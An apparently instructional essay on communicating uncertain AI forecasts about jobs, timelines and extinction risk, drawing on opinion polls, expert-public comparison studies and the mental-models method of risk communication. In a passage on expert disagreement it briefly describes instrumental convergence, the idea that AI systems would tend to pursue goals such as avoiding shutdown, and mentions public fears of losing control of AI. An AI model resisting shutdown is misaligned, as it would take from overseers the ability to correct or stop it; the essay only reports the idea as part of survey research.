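# Communicating Uncertain AI Job and Risk Forecasts to the Public

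## Which AI forecasts reach the public, and why do they worry people?

Communicating AI forecasts is part of risk communication, the field that studies how people understand and act on information about possible harms. An AI forecast is an estimate of what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or how it will affect people's lives, by some future date. Researchers, economists, company heads and professional forecasters publish these estimates, and journalists and politicians pass them on, usually shortened. The estimates are uncertain, and the people who make them disagree, sometimes by decades. Much of the audience, especially in rich countries, is already uneasy about AI.

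The forecasts that reach the most people are about when AI will match human abilities, how many jobs it will take, and whether it could lead to catastrophe.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities for different years. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

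Displacement is the loss of jobs or hours because AI does the work. The best-known forecast of it came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Early in 2026 he warned of an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market, according to Bloomberg's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). On 13 July 2026, economists and technology leaders told governments, companies and the public to prepare for AI's deep impact on the economy (Bramwell, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*).

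Amodei's warning is much more specific than the other. He named a share, a type of job and a range of years, though he gave no probability, and "could" covers everything from a remote chance to a near certainty. The phrase "large-scale job displacement" includes no share or date. Even so, a reader who sees both warnings in the same week will probably treat them as similar.

Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes human extinction or, in some surveys, permanent loss of human control. The median researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5% when asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The subject has since moved into ordinary political news. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI were calling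 for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

### The terms a reader needs

A probability is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how likely something is. Forecasters can estimate the probability of rain or a car accident by counting past cases. They have no such cases for AI taking over a profession or the planet, so the probabilities in AI forecasts are mostly degrees of belief based on the forecaster's judgment. Strictly speaking, a forecast includes an event, a date, and a probability or range of probabilities.

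Calibration is the test of whether a forecaster's numbers deserve trust. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30% of the days given that chance of rain. The test needs many forecasts, because a single wet day after a 30% forecast does not show that the forecaster was wrong. Likewise, no one event can settle whether a 5% extinction estimate was a good one. The best available substitute for testing such an estimate is the forecaster's record on smaller questions with known answers.

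An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster believes has an 80% chance of containing the true value. A forecaster who gives 2029 to 2045 as an 80% interval for the arrival of some AI ability thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will arrive before 2029 or after 2045. A newspaper that prints only "by 2045" leaves out both that chance and the early end of the range.

Exposure, the term that causes the most trouble in stories about jobs, means the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. If AI could help with six of a paralegal's ten tasks, the exposure is 60%. At that level of exposure, a firm might sack paralegals, give each of them more cases, or change nothing because the software costs too much or makes errors that somebody has to catch. Predicting displacement from exposure therefore takes further assumptions about cost, demand and what employers choose to do.

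### What the audience already believes

Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, which asked people whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country over the next 20 years. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a median of 46% across countries expected fewer jobs, 13% little difference and 9% more jobs, while 25% were not sure. (Each figure is a separate median, so they need not add up to 100%.) In 34 of the 37 countries, more people expected job losses than gains.

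The share of people expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% fewer, and in Thailand and the Philippines "not sure" was the most common answer. TechSpot suggests that people in rich countries particularly fear the loss of white-collar jobs, which Amodei had predicted. That is plausible, though the survey did not test it. Pew also found that in many middle-income countries, poorer and less educated people were less likely to expect losses, largely because more of them were unsure.

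The share of US adults who expect fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The survey covered 3,488 adults on 22–28 June and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share rose most among adults under 30, by 12 points from 61% to 73%, compared with 3 points among people aged 50 to 64.

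Quinnipiac University's telephone polls of Americans found a steeper change over a shorter time. Quinnipiac asked whether advances in AI were likely to lead to a decrease in job opportunities, an increase, or not much of a difference. In April 2025, 56% chose a decrease. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), a survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March with a margin of error of 3.3 points, 70% did. The report lists both results under the same question wording, so a change in the question cannot explain the rise. The share choosing "increase" fell from 13% to 7%, and the share choosing "not much of a difference" fell from 24% to 18%.

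The Pew and Quinnipiac figures are nearly the same (71% and 70%), but Pew asked about jobs over 20 years and Quinnipiac asked about job opportunities with no date attached. Neither asked how many jobs would be lost, so someone who expects 1% fewer jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects Amodei's full scenario. The polls show that most Americans expect a loss, and that more of them do than a year or two ago. They cannot show that Americans overestimate the loss, although AI experts tend to be less gloomy about jobs than the public is.

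People are also more pessimistic about the labour market than about their own jobs. Among the 800 employed adults in Quinnipiac's March sample, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer opportunities overall (71% and 73%), but white-collar workers were more likely to be concerned about their own jobs (32% compared with 22%). In a March web survey of 6,594 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, although voters did not see those losses as an immediate threat.

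Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second national poll of adults, released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, a total of 73%. The wording matters because a person can be somewhat concerned that something *could potentially* happen while thinking it very unlikely. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Liberals and conservatives have begun to differ in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% now.

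The pace of AI development also worries people. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders). Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to the pollster's own page, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

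Some of the worry comes from the content of the forecasts. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll across several countries in which people most often named job displacement, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors as concerns. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, made a vivid forecast without a probability when he told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35, loading and unloading, with his own job among the losses.

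Some of the worry comes from distrust of the people who build AI and forecast its effects. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, a group that includes Amodei.

Ignorance does not seem to explain much of the worry. In the March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Knowledge here is self-rated, so the pattern may partly reflect confident people giving confident answers. Even so, it gives little reason to hope that more information alone will calm people down. Worry also does not amount to wanting AI gone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans hopeful about what AI could do for science, and more inclined to slow its development than to stop it.

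### How a study becomes a headline

Few people read the original forecasts. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* examines what happens to job studies on their way to readers, using 28 research publications that news articles and opinion pieces cite most widely. TechEquity is an advocacy group for workers and ends the review with a call to action, which is a reason to check its reasoning carefully.

By TechEquity's count, 13 of the 28 studies find that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, another 13 find it unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs, and 2 find that new jobs will offset any losses. The most alarming numbers usually start from estimates of exposure. Researchers break a job, such as customer service representative, into separate tasks. They then assess whether AI could do each task as well as an expert worker, often by asking an AI model or a person who has never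 done the job. More than half of the 13 displacement studies used an AI model this way, in some cases the same tool they were evaluating. Finally, the researchers count workers with exposed tasks as "at risk", and that count becomes the headline.

Suppose a study finds that 40% of workers hold jobs in which AI could help with at least half the tasks. "Forty percent of workers have highly exposed jobs" is accurate. "Forty percent of jobs at risk" relies on the assumption that employers will replace a worker whenever software can do the tasks. "AI to take 40% of jobs" adds a prediction that isn't in the study.

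TechEquity is right to criticize that last assumption and to point out that a job is more than a set of separate tasks. Its account of the press is weaker. It says the 13 uncertain studies rarely make headlines, yet it chose all 28 because journalists and columnists cite them so often. The even split may have more to do with which studies get cited than with the state of the evidence.

Polls go through the same process. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered what was apparently the same survey, a Politico poll. Seeing a moderate risk is a belief and terror is an emotion, and a person can have either without the other.

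Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) attributes part of the gloom to alarming headlines and predictions of a job-loss "bloodbath", a word Axios itself used in its headline for the Amodei interview. The article adds that AI job losses are far less common than people think, and that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may explain some of the weak hiring of young graduates.

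### Two ways to get it wrong

Critics of the headlines worry that they cause disproportionate fear. A student who reads "40% of jobs at risk" might abandon a career that would have suited her because of a misread exposure score. Unwarranted calm gets less attention and is easy to cause by accident. A reader who learns that exposure studies rest on shaky assumptions may conclude that jobs are safe, but 13 of TechEquity's 28 studies found the outcome unclear, which leaves large losses possible. The small number of job losses so far is also weak evidence about a forecast for the next five years.

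Communication about AI forecasts needs two separate standards, one for what people believe and one for how they feel about it. The first, audience calibration, is how closely listeners' beliefs match the best available forecasts, including the forecasts' uncertainty. Someone who is sure that AI will, or won't, take half of all office jobs is poorly calibrated. If the forecasts turn out to be wrong, a well-calibrated audience will be wrong too.

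Worry is proportionate when it rises and falls with the stated probability and severity of the harm. People told that a harm has a 1% chance should worry less than people told 20%. Proportionate worry can still be strong. A 5% chance of human extinction is a low probability but an enormous risk, and feeling nothing about it is no more proportionate than losing sleep over it. The poll questions above cannot show whether worry is proportionate, because they ask about a direction, such as more or fewer jobs, or a degree of concern, but not about the probability the respondent has in mind.

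## How do experts and the public differ about AI?

Opinion polls record whether people expect more jobs or fewer, which is hard to compare with an expert's forecast. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts and the public the same numerical questions between October 2025 and February 2026. They recruited 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters. The superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, and most earned the title in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

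Each respondent read about three ways AI might develop by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance coding jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all the coding jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents assigned each scenario a probability, with the three adding up to 100%, and forecast how they expected the US economy to turn out. They also made conditional forecasts, which assume that a particular scenario happens.

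| | Economists | AI company and policy experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 (average) | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 (average) | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Yearly GDP growth to 2030 (median) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Adults working or seeking work in 2050 (median) | 58% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid (median) | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |
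| Support for job retraining | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| Support for a universal basic income | 37% | 35% | 39% | 48% |
| Support for a job guarantee | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

Experts and the public make nearly the same economic forecasts. Every group expected GDP to keep growing at about its recent rate of 2.4% a year. Economists explained that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy. The share of adults working or seeking work was 62.6% in January 2025, and the public expected it to fall slightly less by 2050 than economists did. Even that small a decline is consistent with polls in which most Americans expected fewer jobs.

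The samples may not represent the public or experts well. The survey took eight hours on average, and respondents saw background information and historical data as they worked. Of the 1,395 members of the public invited, 401 finished, and they had probably thought harder about the economy than a typical poll respondent. About 3% of the experts contacted finished. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the economists as "leading", but only two of the 69 came from the pool of famous economists that included Nobel laureates.

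The wide gap between economists and the public is over policy. A job guarantee, which would offer any adult a federally funded job paying at least $15 an hour, was supported by 57% of the public and 14% of economists. Most economists opposed it even though they predicted that, of the six policies in the survey, it would do the most to keep people in the labour force.

### A panel that did find a gap in forecasts

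The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, gave different results. Its 339 experts included computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, many of whom had been keen participants in earlier research. It weighted the public's answers to match the US population.

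In the first three monthly surveys, the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. The median expert thought that in 2030 generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours and driverless cars would make 20% of US ride-hailing trips. The median member of the public said 10% and 12%, respectively. Experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or the car, and the public gave 43%.

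The two projects' results may differ because their experts come from different fields. Economists made up 57% of Karger and colleagues' experts but 23% of the panel's experts in the wave they used for comparison. The type of question probably matters more. The gap between the panel's experts and the public disappeared in February 2026, when the panel's members answered a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The median expert and the median member of the public both gave the rapid scenario 20%.

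To forecast AI's share of work hours, it helps to know the current share, which was about 4% in late 2024. Dividing 100% among three written scenarios takes much less knowledge. Someone with no idea could put a third on each, which would give moderate and rapid progress a combined 67%. The public's 59% for those two scenarios is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people know what economists know.

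Experts expected faster progress than the public did, but most people in both groups were too cautious about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In the panel, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would master it by the end of 2030. QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared its hardest tier saturated that month.

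Swedes also have long AI timelines. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people and found that 28% expected artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), typically more than 20 years away. However, 41% thought AI was likely to cause mass unemployment. For many Swedes, then, the fear of job losses does not depend on expecting human-level AI, so correcting only their timelines might not change it.

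### How each group weighs risk against benefit

People can agree on what is likely and still disagree about whether it is good. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios from a set of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", for likelihood within ten years, personal risk, benefit and overall value.

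The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The public's average rating was 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, while the academics' averages were 19 for risk and 15 for benefit. Both groups rated overall value negatively on average, the public at −20 and the academics at −4. These averages depend on the mix of hopeful and alarming scenarios the researchers wrote.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how strongly the benefit and risk ratings were each associated with the overall verdict, holding the other rating constant. Among academics, the weights were 0.62 for benefit and −0.20 for risk, so benefit counted about three times as much. Among the public, the weights were 0.70 and −0.36, a ratio of about two to one. Both groups cared more about benefit than risk, but the public was more sensitive to risk than the academics were.

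Among the public, people who saw more risk in AI also tended to see much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The link was weaker among academics (−0.30). Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which a general feeling that something is good or bad influences how people judge both its risks and its benefits. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) found that telling people about a technology's benefits could lower their estimate of its risks. A campaign about AI's benefits in medicine might therefore make people less worried about losing control of AI without telling them anything about control.

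Expertise may not explain the whole gap. The academics were 78% male with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was 48% male with a median age of 51. Men tend to rate technological risks lower than women do, and the regression comparing the groups did not adjust for sex or age. The researchers recruited the academics through personal networks and email invitations, and 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge of AI.

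### Ignorance, values, exposure or trust?

Experts and the public also disagreed about the risks of nuclear power decades ago. *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first, while risk experts ranked it 20th. But the experts ranked X-rays as riskier than either lay group did.

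The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths from each hazard. Lay people also gave fairly sensible estimates of deaths, but other features shaped their sense of risk. Slovic grouped those features into two dimensions. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who bears it. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new and hard to observe, or when its harm may be delayed. Dread better predicted how risky a technology seemed and how strictly people wanted governments to regulate it.

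Loss of control to AI is new and closely fits Slovic's idea of dread. Brauner and colleagues found that the public thought "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" more likely than the academics did. Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that both groups distinguished supportive systems, such as health monitors, from autonomous ones that make political or military decisions, but the public was quicker to see the autonomous ones as a severe threat. The summary of Robert Wiblin's 2025 podcast interview with Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center also lists uncontrollable AI and the loss of core human abilities among the public's main fears.

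Slovic's dimensions describe the pattern but do not show whether the public is mistaken. According to the knowledge deficit model, people fear new technology because they do not understand it. Its critics argue that the public has different values, faces more of the harm, or has good reason to distrust those in charge.

The evidence on AI partly supports the deficit view. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the public's likelihood ratings were close together while the academics' ranged widely, as one would expect if the public were unsure which scenarios were plausible. But in the expert panel, the less informed group expected less from AI, so hearing the experts' forecasts could reasonably make them more worried. Brauner and colleagues also cite research by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and Quinnipiac found more concern among Americans who said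 they knew a great deal about AI.

Different values are the most natural explanation for the disagreement over the job guarantee, because the public and the economists had similar forecasts, yet the public was four times as likely to support the policy. Part of the gap may also come from factual beliefs about cost or inefficiency that the economists held and the public did not.

Exposure to harm here refers to who loses out if things go badly, not to a job's exposure to AI. Economists and the public both expected the richest 10% of US households to own about 75% of the country's wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. An investor and a call-centre worker could both accept that forecast but have very different reasons to worry about it. The evidence is only suggestive, because none of these studies compared people with similar knowledge but different amounts to lose.

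*When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) summarises a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. The experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medical care, education, jobs and the economy. The gap was narrow on trust and social cohesion, where neither group was optimistic. Distrust of AI company leaders is common, but none of these studies tested whether it accounts for the gap between experts and the public.

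### Why experts disagree with one another

Economists might disagree about AI's effect on jobs because they expect AI to develop in different ways, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that they disagree mainly for the first reason. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, between the two reasons.

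They used a standard identity:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is the economic outcome and S is the AI scenario. E[Var(Y | S)] is the average spread in outcomes when everyone assumes the same scenario, and Var(E[Y | S]) is the spread in average outcomes across scenarios. The researchers then split each part into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the differences between forecasters.

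For economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, the result was:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

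Economists' disagreement about the economy was about 50 times larger than their disagreement about AI progress (16.1% compared with 0.3%). The uncertainty within each economist's own forecast was even larger. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects made up 40% of the variance, and disagreement about scenarios made up 0.2%.

The calculation understates disagreement about AI because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. The researchers had to do this because respondents gave ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Merging them probably matters little for 2030, because forecast growth was only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one. Moving 30 points of probability between the two changes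 expected growth by about 0.2 points.

The 2050 result is less reliable because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the calculation counts that disagreement about AI as an economic one.

Disagreement about extinction seems to have other causes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

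Field's result suggests that some experts dismiss arguments they have never encountered. It could also mean that researchers who already worry about AI risk read more about it, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) had 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, study each other's arguments and look for the questions that divided them. Neither side moved much towards the other. By the end, the concerned group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Since informed people still disagreed after weeks on the problem, a leaflet or news article is unlikely to produce agreement among the public.

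### Which gaps could information close?

The easiest gap to narrow is in knowledge of what AI can already do and how many people use it. Someone who guesses that AI will assist 10% of work hours in 2030 may not know today's figure, which a communicator can supply. Karger and colleagues' public respondents saw historical data and gave forecasts close to the economists'. That is encouraging, but the researchers did not record what respondents believed before they saw the data, so it is unclear how much the data changed their forecasts.

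Experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI, with some putting it at around 1% and others at around 20%, so the public has no single expert figure to learn. Learning about this disagreement could still help people who think that all experts expect disaster, or that none do.

Most of the spread in the economists' job forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty, so even a perfect explanation of their views would leave a listener unsure. Better evidence will have to come from watching what employers do.

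Information is least likely to settle the dispute over policy. Data on the cost of a job guarantee might change some minds, but people would still have to decide how much they are willing to pay for workers' security. The median economist expects labour force participation to fall by less than two percentage points by 2030. A call-centre worker can believe that forecast and still want to know what will happen to the people who account for the decline.

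## How can a communicator learn what an audience already believes?

Polls show that most Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, but not how they think it will happen. One respondent may picture robots unloading lorries, while another pictures a chatbot answering customers, and the same forecast will mean different things to them. Psychologists call a person's picture of how something works, including what causes what, a mental model.

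In the 1990s M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a way to study an audience's mental models before writing a message. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complained in *Our Mental Models Approach* that communicators usually ask technical experts what to tell people, then ask colleagues to approve the draft. Both groups may know little about the audience. When the message fails, communicators may conclude the public is stupid or hysterical.

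### From expert diagram to tested draft

The method starts with a decision that somebody in the audience has to make. The team asks members of the audience about their goals and options, and asks scientists what they know that bears on those options. It then draws an influence diagram, a set of factors joined by arrows. An arrow means that knowing one factor should change your prediction of another. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Kara Morgan and Fischhoff give the example of an arrow from a person's age to severe COVID-19.

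The four researchers' classic case was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. A simple diagram would run from radon in the soil, through cracks in the foundations, to the basement air and then to the risk of cancer. Householders can break this chain by testing the air and having the house ventilated or sealed.

The next step is to hold open-ended interviews with lay people. The interviewer might begin with "Tell me about radon" and keep the diagram in mind, noting which parts people mention, which they miss and what they add. Many people turned out to think of radon as a lasting contaminant, like the chemicals at a toxic waste site, although a radon problem is fairly easy to fix. Someone who believes a house is contaminated for good has little reason to test it, and a leaflet about cancer rates would not change that belief.

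Researchers usually interview a small and varied group, often 10 to 15 people. If a share p of the audience holds a belief and would mention it, the chance of hearing it at least once in n randomly chosen interviews is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Fifteen interviews give a 79% chance of hearing a belief that one person in ten holds, and a 96% chance for one person in five. These figures are only a rough guide, because interviewers choose people for variety, not at random. Fifteen interviews also give a very poor estimate of how common a belief is. If three of the 15 people mention it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. The team therefore turns what it heard into a questionnaire and gives it to a larger sample. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff's version leaves out this survey.

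The survey usually reveals more gaps in knowledge than a leaflet has room to address. A later chapter of the four researchers' book, *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, recommends choosing the facts that would change the most people's decisions. If 60% of the audience holds a false belief, and correcting it would change the decisions of one in five of them, the correction would change the decisions of 12 people in every 100. If 10% lack a fact that would change the decisions of half of them, supplying it would change the decisions of only five in every 100. Supplying a fact that everybody lacks is not useful if it would change no one's judgment or actions.

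Finally, the team runs a think-aloud test of the draft, in which people from the target audience say what they are thinking as they read. This shows the writers where readers get confused, look for information that isn't there, or misunderstand a sentence. The writers then revise the draft and test it again.

### How well it has worked

Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *Designing Risk Communications*, used the method to design radon brochures. Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, then compared three radon brochures using think-aloud sessions, problems to solve and a true-false test. People taking the test could answer true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false or false. These options separate people who are sure of something wrong from people who are guessing, and the two groups need different help.

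*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches from February 2014, covers both radon studies. The reviewers found that the new design had a better structure than all seven brochures in Atman and colleagues' comparison. Across topics, they found more than 100 papers that applied the method, but only 12 in which researchers wrote a message and tested it. All 12 reported a benefit on at least one measure.

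These results are good, but the tests were weak. Eight of the 12 studies had a control group, and five assigned people to groups at random. Only four tested the message on the people it was meant for. The researchers usually wrote both the message and the quiz, so people who read their message had an advantage over people who read a rival leaflet that left out some of the answers. Studies that found no benefit may also have gone unpublished.

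One of the stronger trials, by Downs and colleagues, tested a video about contraception and sexually transmitted disease on young women. The control groups got a book with the same content or a brochure. The video did not raise knowledge significantly more than the control materials did, but six months later, women in the control groups were about twice as likely to have a diagnosed infection. With only a knowledge test, the researchers would have missed this benefit. The difference may be due to the video format rather than the mental-models research behind it.

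Radon and contraception are mostly matters for individuals, but Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, adapted the method for public decisions about emerging technologies. A voter cannot remove the risks of AI from her home as she can with radon, but she can support or oppose a rule about AI. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, include support for nanotechnology and geoengineering among the decisions that such messages should inform. When the audience has no direct action to take, the review suggests that attitudes may be a better outcome to test than behaviour. For a contested policy, though, a change in attitude does not by itself show that a message succeeded, because an accurate message might leave people more opposed.

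### The method applied to AI and jobs

For a call-centre worker deciding whether to retrain, the relevant chain of causes starts with what AI can do, which determines which of her tasks it affects. Firms then decide whether to adopt it. Adoption changes costs and prices, which change how much customers buy, and that affects how many people firms hire. The chain ends with her own options, such as moving to another job or learning a new one.

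Suppose her job's exposure is 60% and her firm brings in AI software. Once agents have checked the software's work, the average call takes six minutes instead of ten. A firm with 100 agents now needs 60 of them, if the number of calls stays the same. But calls have become cheaper, so the firm may offer phone support to more customers. If the number of calls rises by half, it needs 90 agents. In general:

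workers needed after ÷ workers needed before = (1 − s) × (1 + g)

Here s is the share of time saved per call and g is the growth in calls. If the software saves 40% of the time, employment holds steady only if calls grow by 67%. Suppose only half the industry adopts the software, and calls rise by half at those firms. The industry then needs 95 agents for every 100 it had. An exposure of 60% is therefore compatible with either a 40% or a 5% cut in jobs.

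The firm that needs 90 agents may not have to dismiss anybody. If 20 agents leave each year, it can reach 90 in six months by not replacing them. The people who lose out are those who would have applied for those jobs.

Each link in this chain suggests a lay belief that an interviewer should listen for. Most of these are guesses about what people believe, because no study named here has interviewed people about the whole chain.

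| Link | Belief to listen for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI ability | "AI has to think like a person before it can take jobs" | Hypothesis; a Swedish survey suggests many people don't believe it |
| Tasks affected | "Exposed means replaced" | Hypothesis; TechEquity found the idea in studies and headlines, not in readers |
| Adoption by firms | "Once AI can do it, firms will use it" | Hypothesis; US forecasts give weak evidence against it |
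| Prices and demand | "There is only so much work to go round" | Hypothesis |
| Hiring | "Losing jobs to AI means layoffs" | Hypothesis |
| A worker's options | "It will happen to other people" or "There is nothing I can do" | Polls fit the first belief, but nobody has tested the reasons; the second is a hypothesis |

The evidence on what the public believes about AI adoption is indirect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected less use of AI at work in 2030 than the experts did. People who thought that firms would use AI as soon as it could do a task should expect it to spread quickly, so the public may expect firms to be slow. But people may also have a low opinion of AI's abilities or not know how much firms already use it. An interview could distinguish these explanations.

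Far more Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities than worry about their own job. Both views could be right if the losses fall on a minority of workers or on people not yet hired, so the gap is not necessarily wishful thinking.

A lay belief is not wrong just because it differs from an economist's. The statement "firms will replace people whenever they can" might turn out to describe some industries fairly. A survey should mark answers right or wrong only for statements with settled answers, such as "A job can be highly exposed to AI and still gain workers", which is true because exposure measures tasks rather than employment. For other statements, it can only record how many people believe them and how strongly.

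### What people mean by "AI" and "uncertain"

An interviewer should first find out what the person thinks AI is. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) covers two national US surveys of how laypeople define AI, one about AI at work and one about AI in everyday life. Studying the two separately makes sense because a warehouse worker may use a chatbot for recipes at home but think of AI at work as a robot arm, and could take "AI is improving quickly" to refer to either.

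People can also misunderstand familiar words. For *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* (2022), Berg, Shortt and colleagues interviewed 15 Norwegians about COVID-19 in early 2021. Norway's public health institute classed hugging as "contact transmission", but none of the 15 did. Those who used the official terms often didn't realise that their meaning differed from the institute's. "Exposure" in AI job forecasts could easily cause the same confusion, since in ordinary speech being exposed to something means being in danger from it.

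People also fill gaps in the information they receive. A 79-year-old woman had read that the virus could survive on surfaces for three days, so she started washing her clementines, even though she was going to peel them. Information about the health consequences made some of the people Berg and colleagues interviewed panic, and made others more aware.

Uncertainty can mean different things to different people. For *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), researchers in New Zealand asked 31 people what makes the science of earthquakes, storms and other hazards uncertain. Participants wrote their ideas on sticky notes, grouped them and drew links between the groups to make a map. The 11 scientists talked about formal models of risk and likelihood, while the ten lay people talked more about control and safety. People with more scientific training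 also drew more organised maps.

If the same holds for AI, someone who hears "a 20% chance" may still want to know whether anybody is in charge. This fits Slovic's finding that hazards seem more dreadful when people feel they cannot control them. The New Zealand study was small, though, and people who live with earthquakes may think about uncertainty differently from people worried about their jobs.

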